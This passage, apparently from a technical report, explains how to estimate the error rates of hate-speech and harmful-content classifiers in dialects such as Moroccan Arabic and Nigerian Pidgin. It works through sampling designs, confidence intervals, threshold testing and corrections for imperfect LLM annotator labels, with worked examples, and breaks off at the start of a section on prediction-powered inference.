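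MARBERTv2's macro F1 in Moroccan was 0.85, the lowest of the six varieties. Moroccan prompts made up about a tenth of the test but accounted for around two fifths of the errors. The Moroccan part of the test was harder than the Algerian and Palestinian parts because its prompts on self-harm, violence and harassment include both harmful and harmless examples. The Syrian prompts on these subjects also include both, yet the model scored 0.96 in Syrian, which suggests that Moroccan itself is more difficult for it. Zaghouani and colleagues suspect that its pre-training data contained too little North African Arabic. Alternatively, the Moroccan team may have written subtler prompts than the Syrian team.

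### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

Random samples of real posts avoid most of these problems, but they are expensive because almost everything in them is harmless. For *NAIJAHATE* (2024), Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets from users in Nigeria. Most were in English and 7% were in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. Annotators from four of the country's largest ethnic groups labelled a random sample of 30,000 tweets, with three people judging each one, and found 49 that were hateful.

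The researchers also built enriched samples, which makes it possible to see what a search leaves out. They built one by searching for tweets that contained words from lists of 89 hateful terms and 45 names for often-targeted groups. They built another from the tweets that ten classifiers had scored highest.

| How the researchers found the tweets | Share that were hateful | Hateful tweets with none of the listed words |
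| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | About a third | 7.5% |
| Highest classifier scores | 50% | 70.8% |
| At random | 0.16% | 93.8% |

A test set built from the keyword search would therefore provide almost no information about the great majority of hateful tweets. Searching with several classifiers found more varied hate, but it can't find posts that all of them score low.

Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers by average precision, which measures how well the scores rank hateful posts above harmless ones. A program goes down the list of posts from the highest score, calculates the share of posts so far that are hateful each time it reaches a hateful one, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the prevalence of hateful posts.

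| Classifier | Highest-scored tweets | Random tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NaijaXLM-T, pre-trained on Nigerian tweets | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| BERTweet, pre-trained on English tweets | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Perspective API | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| XLM-T, fine-tuned on HateXplain | 51.8% | 0.6% |

The researchers fine-tuned the top two classifiers on about 4,000 labelled Nigerian tweets. The classifier trained on HateXplain's mostly American posts gave high scores to tweets containing "ya k*ke", Hausa for "how are you", because the second word is an antisemitic slur in the United States.

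Much of the drop between the columns would occur even if the classifiers' error rates were the same on both sets of tweets, because a random ranking would score about 50% on the highest-scored tweets and 0.16% on the random ones. The order of the classifiers changed little, which suggests that an enriched set can be good enough for choosing between them.

The error rates follow from the results on human review. If moderators read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 60% of the hateful ones. In the sample, that means reading 300 tweets to find about 29 of the 49 hateful tweets. At that threshold, the false positive rate is about 0.9%, the false negative rate is 40%, and roughly one flag in ten is correct. On a test set in which 30% of the tweets were hateful, the same error rates would make 97% of the flags correct.

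Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so moderators reading 1% of them would read about 9,200 a day. They would have to read ten times as many to raise the share of hateful tweets they found from 60% to 76%.

Requiring several high scores from the same person is another way to reduce false positives. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes an experiment that used NaijaXLM-T to find Nigerian users who spread ethnic hate. Users qualified if they had posted, shared or liked at least two posts with a hate score above 0.9 and a sufficiently high score for an ethnic target. In a manual check of 50 such users, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. This method is useful for studying groups, but a platform would still need to check each post before deleting it.

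### HateDay and newer models

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to eight languages and four English-speaking countries. For each language and country, three annotators labelled each of 20,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

Mean average precision across models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Perspective API scored 89.6% on HateCheck in Arabic but only 10.2% on random Arabic tweets. In French, its scores were 96.9% and 37.7%. Prevalence again explains part of these gaps. For example, about 68% of the sentences generated for *SEAHateCheck* are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 68% on a test with that composition.

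Insults that target nobody's identity were another cause, making up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Under the guidelines, "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is offensive but not hateful, so flagging it is an error in this test. An operator whose rules also prohibit personal insults would count some of these flags as correct and so measure higher precision.

In these results, models also did better where existing training datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76. The number of labelled texts had no clear relationship with performance. This evidence is tentative because there were only a dozen samples, but it suggests that a developer should find out who the usual targets are in a dialect before collecting thousands more labels.

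For most of the languages and countries, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hate. Reviewing 10% would find 70% to 90%, except in Turkish, where it would find 40%. Ten percent of a day's English tweets was 5.1 million.

The models in these two projects are now old. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested GPT-5.1 on a larger sample from the same day, labelled under Twitter's hateful conduct policy. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging so many harmless ones that its precision was very low. The model was not fine-tuned, and later models may do better. There seem to be no published results for newer models on the random Nigerian sample.

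The best conventional classifiers had the same trouble as GPT-5.1 making final decisions, but they were useful for choosing which tweets people should read. On average, the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained half of the hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators first read high-scoring tweets that were already attracting likes and replies. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the exposure to hate in German. Arabic would need at least ten times as many because of the number of tweets and the weaker classifiers.

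None of these figures gives an error rate for Moroccan Arabic. The Arabic samples combine all the dialects, and a team of three annotators is unlikely to know them all well. A developer who wants a representative test in one dialect has to draw a new sample, which will contain very little harm. Under Twitter's policy, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages, and 0.025% were both hateful and violent. At those rates, 300 random posts would contain about one hateful post, and 30,000 would contain seven or eight that were also violent.

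## Error rates from a few hundred native-speaker labels

Even if native speakers label every text correctly, an error rate measured on a few hundred texts can be far from the true rate, because it depends on which texts were randomly drawn. A developer can calculate how large this sampling error is likely to be. This section assumes that every label is right, and the next section covers the separate error that wrong labels cause.

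### The Wilson interval

A classifier that misses 6 of 30 harmful texts has a measured false negative rate of 20%. Researchers usually show the uncertainty in that figure with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of harmful texts. Here it gives 6% to 34%.

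That formula works badly when n is small or p is close to 0. If the classifier missed none of the 30 texts, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if 30 texts had proved it perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the result. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a classifier misses 6 of 30 harmful texts, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate is about 10% to 37%. It might miss one harmful text in ten or more than one in three.

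| Misses | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 60 of 300 | 20% | 16% to 25% |

For the false negative rate, n includes only the texts the speakers labelled "harmful". A developer with 300 labels, of which 30 are "harmful", has to use the second row of the table.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested formulas for confidence intervals on simulated test results with known true rates. With 100 test items, the textbook 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval was accurate even for small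 samples, as was a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and updates on the data.

All these formulas assume that the texts are independent, which they often aren't. To test LionGuard 2 on misspellings, Tan and colleagues made five altered copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench, and F1 fell by 1.5 points. The 6,705 copies came from only 1,341 texts. If the classifier usually gives all five copies of a text the same label, an interval based on 6,705 texts would be less than half as wide as it should be. Messages from one conversation or one author cause a milder form of the same problem. In the simulations with related items, only a Bayesian model that took the grouping into account gave accurate intervals at every sample size. For a developer drawing a new sample, taking one message per author is easier.

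### When speakers find no harmful text

A random sample of unflagged texts will often contain nothing harmful. If speakers find no harmful texts among n, the true share is probably below 3/n, an upper limit known as the rule of three.

The rule comes from the chance of finding no harmful texts in a sample of n, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of all texts is harmful. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. If the true share were any higher, the sample would include at least one harmful text more than 95% of the time. With 300 texts, the upper limit is 1%. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3%, because it leaves 2.5% rather than 5% above the upper end.

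An upper limit of 1% may be far above the true share. Among the 30,000 random Nigerian tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled, the 1% with the highest scores contained 60% of the hateful ones. That leaves about 20 hateful tweets among the other 29,700, or 0.07%. Someone who drew 300 of these 29,700 at random would find no hate about 82% of the time. They could then say only that the share was probably below 1%, which is about 15 times the true figure.

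### An example with 600 labels

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages and flags 2,000. Speakers label 300 random flagged messages and find 180 harmful, then label 300 random unflagged messages and find 3 harmful. (All the counts are invented.)

1. The share of flags that are correct is 180/300, or 60%, so the classifier caught about 1,200 harmful messages and wrongly flagged about 800 harmless ones.
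2. The share of unflagged messages that are harmful is 3/300, or 1%. There are 98,000 unflagged messages, so the classifier missed about 980 harmful ones.
3. The false negative rate is 980 / (980 + 1,200), or 45%.
4. The false positive rate is 800 / (100,000 − 2,180), or 0.8%.

The Wilson interval for 3 harmful messages in 300 is 0.34% to 2.9%, or about 330 to 2,840 missed messages. If the number caught stays at 1,200, the false negative rate could be anywhere from 22% to 70%, even though all 600 labels are correct.

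The labels on flagged messages add little to this uncertainty. Their interval of 54% to 65% would, on its own, move the false negative rate only between 43% and 47%. To combine both sources of uncertainty, a developer can draw thousands of plausible pairs of shares from the Bayesian model, calculate the false negative rate for each pair, and take the middle 95% of the results. In this example, that barely changes the range.

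The same labels measure the false positive rate much more precisely, at roughly 0.7% to 0.9%, because the developer sampled the flagged messages separately. If the developer had drawn all 600 messages at random, only about 12 would have been flagged and about five of those would have been harmless, giving an interval of 0.4% to 2.0%. The range for the false negative rate would have been about the same, because nearly all of the 600 would have been unflagged.

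Moving labels from the flagged to the unflagged group helps only a little. With 100 flagged and 500 unflagged messages, and the same shares, the false negative rate would lie between 26% and 65%.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) recommend this kind of estimate for large platforms. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but it doesn't specify which indicators. Wei and colleagues show why plain accuracy would be a poor choice. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from English-language news sites, where 5.9% of the comments were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but missed two thirds of the toxic ones.

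They propose estimating the share of harm among unflagged content to within a fifth of its true value. They call this share the "false negative rate", a term that usually means the share of harmful content a classifier misses. In their example the share was 4.1%, and that precision would put the proportion of toxic comments caught between 29% and 38%. Reaching it with simple random sampling takes about 2,200 labels when the share is 4.1% and about 9,500 when it is 1%. A platform can pay for that many labels in English, but few dialect projects could.

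### Sampling unflagged texts by score band

Unflagged messages are not all equally likely to be harmful. One that scored just below the threshold is a better place to look than one that scored almost zero. In stratified sampling, a developer divides the messages into bands by score and draws a random sample from each. Suppose speakers label 100 messages from each of three bands instead of 300 from the whole unflagged group:

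| Score band | Messages | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated harmful in band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the threshold | 3,000 | 100 | 20 | 600 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 100 | 2 | 300 |
| Lowest | 80,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the harmful share in each band multiplied by the number of messages in that band. With this reweighting, each labelled message in the top band represents 30 messages, each in the middle band 150, and each in the lowest band 800. The total is 900 missed messages, so the false negative rate is 900 / (900 + 1,200), or 43%.

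Reweighting is essential. Speakers labelled 22 of the 300 messages (7.3%) as harmful. Without reweighting, the developer would apply that share to all 98,000 unflagged messages and estimate almost 7,200 missed messages and a false negative rate of 86%.

If the true shares in the three bands are 20%, 2% and 0.1%, this design lowers the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed messages from about 560 to 350. Simple random sampling would need about 780 labels to do as well. Wei and colleagues found that the best stratified designs needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did, while the worst saved none. They formed the bands with a language model trained on about 11,000 labelled English comments, and a dialect classifier would probably sort messages less well.

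The false negative rate is still uncertain because of the lowest band. By the rule of three, finding nothing harmful in 100 messages leaves an upper limit of 3%, or 2,400 of the band's 80,000 messages. Adding those to the 900 missed messages already estimated would raise the false negative rate from 43% to 73%. If speakers had found one harmful message among the 100, the estimate would have risen by 800 messages and the rate to 59%. To show that the band probably holds no more than 120 harmful messages, a tenth of the number the classifier caught, speakers would have to label 2,000 of its messages and find none harmful.

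A Bayesian interval doesn't avoid this problem. It usually starts from the assumption that every rate is equally likely. If speakers label 100 messages from a band and find no harm, this gives an average estimate of 1 in 102. Across the band's 80,000 messages, that is 784 harmful ones, almost as many as in the other two bands together, and they come entirely from the assumption.

In a dialect, harmful messages that use unknown slang can end up in the lowest band, because a classifier that has never seen "bbfa" used as an insult may score it close to zero. So it is risky to assume that this band is almost free of harm, though that may be reasonable for many English systems. The bands don't have to come from the classifier under test. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor choice of bands makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people label a random sample from every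 band. A developer could therefore split the lowest band with a second classifier or a speaker's list of new slang, and label more of the messages that either one flags.

Evidence from another field suggests that sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately doesn't guarantee enough positives. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check of a program that scans records of AI agents at work for violations. The plan was for people to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per benchmark, because a random sample would have contained too few violations. The reviewers still struggled to reach the target of 100 confirmed violations, and the intervals for the share of violations that the program caught were wide.

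### How many labels each band should get

The most efficient division, called Neyman allocation, gives a band more labels if it is larger or if its labels vary more. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that this method is optimal when the variation in each band is known. In the example above, it would assign about 62, 108 and 130 labels to the three bands. Equal numbers are nearly as good, since the typical error would fall only from 350 to 340.

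A developer doesn't know the variation within each band in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend a pilot in which speakers label a few texts from each band. The developer uses the results to divide the remaining labels among the bands. The researchers add one imaginary harmful text and one imaginary harmless text to each band's results, because otherwise a band with no harmful texts in the pilot would appear to have no variation and get no more labels. They also recommend putting the same number of texts in each band, but found that adding more bands didn't help when harm was rare.

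Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, suggest starting with a simpler rule, which is to give each score band labels in proportion to its size and average the results. They studied people's ratings of chatbot answers, using about 160 to 720 labels per evaluation. Once they had divided the answers into ten bands, the best simple correction based on the scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Allocating labels out of proportion to band size sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when the automatic judge was confident and people's ratings still varied.

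Proportional allocation would work poorly in the example with 98,000 unflagged messages. It would assign only nine labels to the top band, where most of the missed harm is, and lower the typical error only from 560 to 530. Liu and colleagues' data covered common outcomes, such as which of two answers people preferred, whereas harm is rare and concentrated in a few bands. Their warning about confident scores still applies, because it describes what happens with unfamiliar slang. A sensible compromise is to take extra labels from the higher bands but keep at least a third for the lowest.

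Importance sampling gives each text its own chance of selection, which is higher if the classifier is more likely to be wrong about it. Each selected text then gets a weight that offsets that chance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares importance sampling within bands with random sampling. On images of handwritten digits, with an error rate of 1% and 100 labels, its squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On records of credit card customers, with an error rate of 19% and 500 labels, it was about 30% smaller.

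None of their six datasets contained text, and they measured the overall error rate instead of the share of harmful cases missed. They acknowledge that the method can fail when the selection chances are badly wrong. A message with an unknown insult and a score near zero would have a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight. Most samples would leave out such messages and underestimate the missed harm, but the occasional sample that included one would greatly overestimate it.

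In active testing, a program chooses each new text based partly on the labels collected so far. According to *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), some earlier methods instead split texts into bands by the model's confidence and drew at random within each band. Developers can combine active testing with bands, since the newer method in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also works within fixed bands. But with a few hundred labels and a classifier whose confidence may be unreliable in the dialect, plain random sampling within bands is easier to check and harder to get wrong.

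### Setting a threshold and testing it

Labels that a developer used to choose a threshold can't also show how well that threshold works. If the developer has 30 harmful texts and chooses the highest threshold that still catches all of them, the false negative rate measured on those texts is guaranteed to be 0%.

The classifier will miss a new harmful text that scores lower than all 30. Any of the 31 texts is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 31, or about 3%. With only ten harmful texts, it would be 1 in 11, or 9%. If the developer instead accepts three misses among the 30, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the expected rate on new texts is 4 in 31, or 13%, and the actual rate could easily be from 4% to 27%.

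The same thing happens when a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best F1, or compares several classifiers or prompts on the audit sample. The winner scores best partly by chance on those texts. The measured rates become less trustworthy each time the developer changes the classifier and repeats the process.

Liu and colleagues found a related effect in tests on question-answering systems. When they used pilot labels both to decide how to divide the remaining labels and to calculate the final result, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

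The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold without using native-speaker labels. A developer can keep a default such as 0.5, or base the threshold on how many messages reviewers can read. If they can read 2,000 of every 100,000 messages, the developer can set the threshold at the score that flags 2% of unlabelled messages. All the labels are then available for testing.

If the threshold has to depend on labels, the developer should split them at random before looking at any scores, keeping messages from the same author or conversation in the same part. The split makes the test less precise because it leaves fewer texts to test on. With 60 harmful texts, a classifier that misses 12 has an interval of 12% to 32% for its miss rate. If half of those texts are used to set the threshold, 30 remain for the test, and 6 misses give an interval of 10% to 37%.

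Cross-validation uses every label for testing instead of setting aside a fixed part. The developer divides the labels into, for example, five parts, sets a threshold on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. But the resulting error rate comes from five slightly different thresholds, not the final one, and the usual confidence intervals don't apply exactly because the five training sets overlap. For a classifier that will delete posts, a separate test set is better, even though it gives a wider interval.

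### RabakBench's published intervals

RabakBench, the Singaporean test set described earlier, has 1,341 texts in each language, and Chua and colleagues published 95% intervals for their F1 scores. Amazon's guard system has an F1 of 66.50 in Singlish, with an interval of 66.42 to 66.58. That interval is only 0.16 points wide, which would be remarkably narrow for a sample of that size. The following check is this report's own calculation from the published scores.

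Amazon's system has an F1 of 0.59 on a 100-point scale in Chinese, with a published interval of 0.57 to 0.61. About 1,027 of the texts are labelled harmful, so an F1 that low means the system caught about three of them. If it wrongly flagged nothing, catching two would give an F1 of 0.39, three would give 0.58, and four would give 0.78. The interval therefore rules out a count even one higher or lower, although a new sample of texts could easily have changed the count by that much.

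For the Singlish score, a standard approximation for large samples gives

standard error of F1 ≈ √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (number flagged + number harmful))

with F1 written as a fraction. F1 alone doesn't reveal how many texts the system flagged, but the possible range is limited. If it flagged no harmless texts, it must have flagged about 510 in total, and if it flagged all 314 harmless ones, about 980. The standard error is therefore between 1.2 and 1.4 points, and the 95% interval should be between 4.8 and 5.5 points wide. A reasonable interval for Amazon's score is about 64 to 69, roughly 30 times as wide as the published one.

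The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two kinds of bootstrap interval. In both, a program draws 1,341 texts from the original set, allowing repeats, calculates F1, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of those scores is the interval a reader needs, because it shows how much F1 varies from one sample to another. An interval for the average of the 1,000 scores is narrower by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. It shows only how precisely the program has calculated that average, and it keeps narrowing as the program draws more samples.

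Dividing the expected width of 4.8 to 5.5 points by 32 gives 0.15 to 0.17 points, which matches the published 0.16. The same calculation reproduces the published widths of 0.04 points for Amazon's Chinese score and 0.20 points for LlamaGuard 3 in Singlish. For Perspective API in Singlish, it predicts about 0.2 points, but the published width is 0.27, possibly because Perspective covers fewer of RabakBench's categories and so its score may rest on fewer harmful texts. The number of repeats is a guess based on the widths, but an interval for the average explains the published figures far better than an ordinary bootstrap interval.

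The correction matters most for systems with similar scores. Microsoft's system scored 66.70 in Singlish, Amazon's 66.50 and OpenAI's 66.00, and the published intervals for the three do not overlap. The corrected intervals are about five points wide, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. Large gaps, such as the 24 points between WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, remain clear after the correction.

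Even a correct interval covers only sampling error. Tan and colleagues reported different Singlish scores on RabakBench for two of these systems, 69.6 for Amazon's and 64.0 for OpenAI's. Amazon's score changed by 3.1 points, about 20 times the width of its published interval. A change in the services, the test data or how the researchers matched categories could explain the differences.

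## Correcting for labels that are themselves wrong

The intervals in the previous section account only for sampling error. If some reference labels are wrong, the measured error rates are wrong too, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct them. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new diagnostic method against an older, imperfect one, and they developed several of the corrections below.

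### How wrong labels distort error rates

Suppose an LLM annotator labels 10,000 messages, of which 500 (5%) are harmful. The annotator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it labels 450 of the harmful messages "harmful", along with 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones. A developer uses these labels to test a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so the classifier's actual false negative rate is 20% and its actual false positive rate is 5%.

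We first assume that the classifier and the annotator err independently. Among truly harmful messages, the classifier is equally likely to miss those the annotator missed and those the annotator caught, and the same holds for mistakes on harmless messages.

1. The classifier flags 80% of the 450 harmful messages that the annotator labelled correctly, which is 360.
2. It also flags 5% of the 475 harmless messages that the annotator labelled "harmful", which is about 24.
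3. It therefore flags 384 of the 925 messages labelled "harmful", or 41%.

The measured false negative rate is 59%, almost three times the true rate, because more than half of the "harmful" labels are wrong. The classifier correctly leaves nearly all of those mislabelled messages unflagged, and the test counts each one as a miss. The measured false positive rate is 5.4%, close to the true rate, because nearly all the messages labelled "harmless" are harmless.

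Suppose that the classifier shares as many of the annotator's errors as its own error rates allow. The 400 harmful messages it flags are all among the 450 that the annotator labelled "harmful", and the 475 harmless messages it flags are the same 475 that the annotator mislabelled. It then flags 875 of the 925 messages labelled "harmful", or 95%, and none of the messages labelled "harmless".

| Classifier's errors | Measured false negative rate | Measured false positive rate |
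| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of the annotator's | 59% | 5.4% |
| Shared as far as possible | 5% | 0% |
| True rates | 20% | 5% |

A classifier that copied the annotator's labels would appear perfect, although it would miss 10% of the harmful messages and flag 5% of the harmless ones. Training a classifier on labels from the same annotators that label its test set, as happened with LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, tends to make it look more accurate than it is.

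Much weaker correlation between errors can still distort measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test finds only half of the true cases and produces no false positives. If the correlation between the two tests' results among sick patients is 0.4, a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96%.

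The distortion from label errors also depends on how common harm is. If half of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same labels with independent errors would make the classifier appear to catch 76% of the harm, close to the true 80%. Labels that are good enough for a test set enriched with harmful messages can therefore be useless on a random sample, where harm is rarer.

Real LLM annotators can be worse than this invented one. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), gpt-5-mini found 91.8% of the texts that people had labelled hateful, but its published precision and accuracy imply a specificity of about 0.82. At 5% prevalence, if labels of that quality had independent errors, the same classifier would appear to catch 21% of the harm.

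### Correcting with known label error rates

If a developer knows how often the labels are wrong, simple algebra can recover the true prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Write p for the share of texts labelled "harmful", θ for the true prevalence, q₁ for the labels' sensitivity and q₀ for their specificity. Correctly labelled harmful texts and wrongly labelled harmless ones both contribute to p:

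p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, p is 9.25%, so θ is (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 5%. The formula assumes that q₁ and q₀ are correct for these texts, but the prevalence can differ from that in the texts the developer used to measure them.

A related formula corrects the classifier's sensitivity. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two versions on simulated data and found that one by Staquet and colleagues worked better:

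sensitivity = (flagged × q₀ − flagged but labelled "harmless") / (labelled "harmful" − all texts × (1 − q₀))

If the errors are independent, the classifier flags 875 messages, and about 491 of them are labelled "harmless". The formula gives (831 − 491) / (925 − 500), or 340/425, which equals the true value of 80%.

When harm is rare, a small error in the labels' assumed specificity can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If the developer assumes a specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected sensitivity falls to 66%. At 0.94 it rises to 102%, which is impossible. Speakers would have to label about 1,800 harmless texts to measure a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that impossible results can occur when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%.

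The formula also requires the classifier's errors to be independent of the annotator's, and both versions failed in the simulations where they were not. Suppose the classifier and the annotator both wrongly flag the same 109 harmless messages, instead of the 24 expected by chance. The measured sensitivity is then 51% and the corrected sensitivity is 100%, even though the classifier misses a fifth of the harmful messages. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the formula gives 196%. A developer can tell that this is wrong, but might take 100% as a good result.

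### Intervals and calibration labels

Developers usually have to estimate the annotator's error rates from texts that speakers have also labelled, called calibration labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for Rogan and Gladen's estimate that includes this extra uncertainty. If the annotator labels n texts, and speakers supply m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful calibration texts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

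[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term shrinks as the annotator labels more texts, which costs little, but the other two shrink only if speakers do more work. For small samples, the researchers add one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to each calibration group.

In one simulation, the annotator had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, with 1,000 test texts and 200 calibration texts. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, whatever that share was. Intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

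Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the calibration labels:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

In their procedure, speakers first label a small pilot, for example ten harmful and ten harmless texts. The developer uses the pilot to estimate the annotator's error rates, then applies the rule to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds of text. In the example with 5% prevalence and 300 calibration labels, the rule assigns about 262 labels to harmless texts and 38 to harmful ones. The standard error of the estimated prevalence is then 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for an equal split.

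Following the rule is hard because nobody knows which texts are harmful until speakers have read them. Speakers would have to read about 760 randomly chosen texts to find 38 harmful ones. Searching for known insults is quicker, but it would make the annotator's sensitivity look too high, just as an enriched test set does for a classifier's.

The 300 labels would actually do better without the annotator. If speakers label 300 random messages and the developer simply reports the share that are harmful, the standard error is 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected estimate has the smaller variance. For an annotator that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts, with many calibration labels, the required accuracy is:

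| Prevalence | Accuracy needed to beat speakers' labels alone |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 85% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

None of the seven models tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Weak annotators and borrowed error rates

Rogan and Gladen's formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, or Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. The lower J is, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when J is low or when a developer measures it in one setting and reuses it in another.

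Fiedler's clearest example uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Two chatbots, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both scores with error rates measured only on Qwen 2.5's answers, which put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The correction increased the error, and the interval excluded the true difference.

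Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. With separate error rates for each chatbot, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which is too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each setting and the difference between them, with intervals. But a shared correction can still be wrong when the interval for the difference includes zero. This happened on maths questions, where the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind even though the two chatbots were almost equal.

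Fiedler studied chatbots, but the same algebra applies when a developer measures an annotator's error rates in standard Arabic and reuses them for Moroccan Arabic. Suppose that in standard Arabic the annotator has the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 used above, but in Moroccan Arabic these are 0.70 and 0.90. With a true prevalence of 5%, the annotator would label 13% of Moroccan messages harmful, and correcting that figure with the standard Arabic error rates would give an estimated prevalence of 9.4%.

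The estimate of the classifier's error rate is even less accurate. If the classifier's errors are independent of the annotator's, it would appear to catch 25% of the harm before correction and 35% after, when it really catches 80%. The correction removes only a small part of the error, so someone who trusted it would conclude that a fairly good classifier misses most of the harm in Moroccan Arabic.

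There is some evidence that annotators' accuracy varies in this way. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared language models with people in judging whether chatbots had complied with requests for misinformation or refused them. Agreement was typically above 85%, including in Arabic, but notably lower and more variable in Igbo. That task is probably easier than recognising a veiled insult. *Translate, then Detect* tested toxicity detection directly and found that language models labelled text less consistently in languages with fewer resources. Translating the text first improved the model's accuracy in six of seven such languages. Neither study measured a dialect separately from its standard language, so a developer working on Moroccan Arabic, for example, has to measure the loss of accuracy themselves.

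Measuring an annotator's sensitivity takes more labels than one might expect. A random sample of 300 texts at 5% prevalence contains about 15 harmful ones. If the annotator recognises 14 of them, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 70.2% to 98.8%, which includes the 90% in standard Arabic and nearly includes the 70% in Moroccan. Failing to find a difference with so few harmful texts is weak evidence that there is none.

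### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require anyone to know the annotator's error rates. It takes the average of the machine labels on a large set of texts, then adds the average difference between speakers' and machine labels on a small audit sample:

estimate = average machine label, all texts + average (speaker's label − machine label), audit sample

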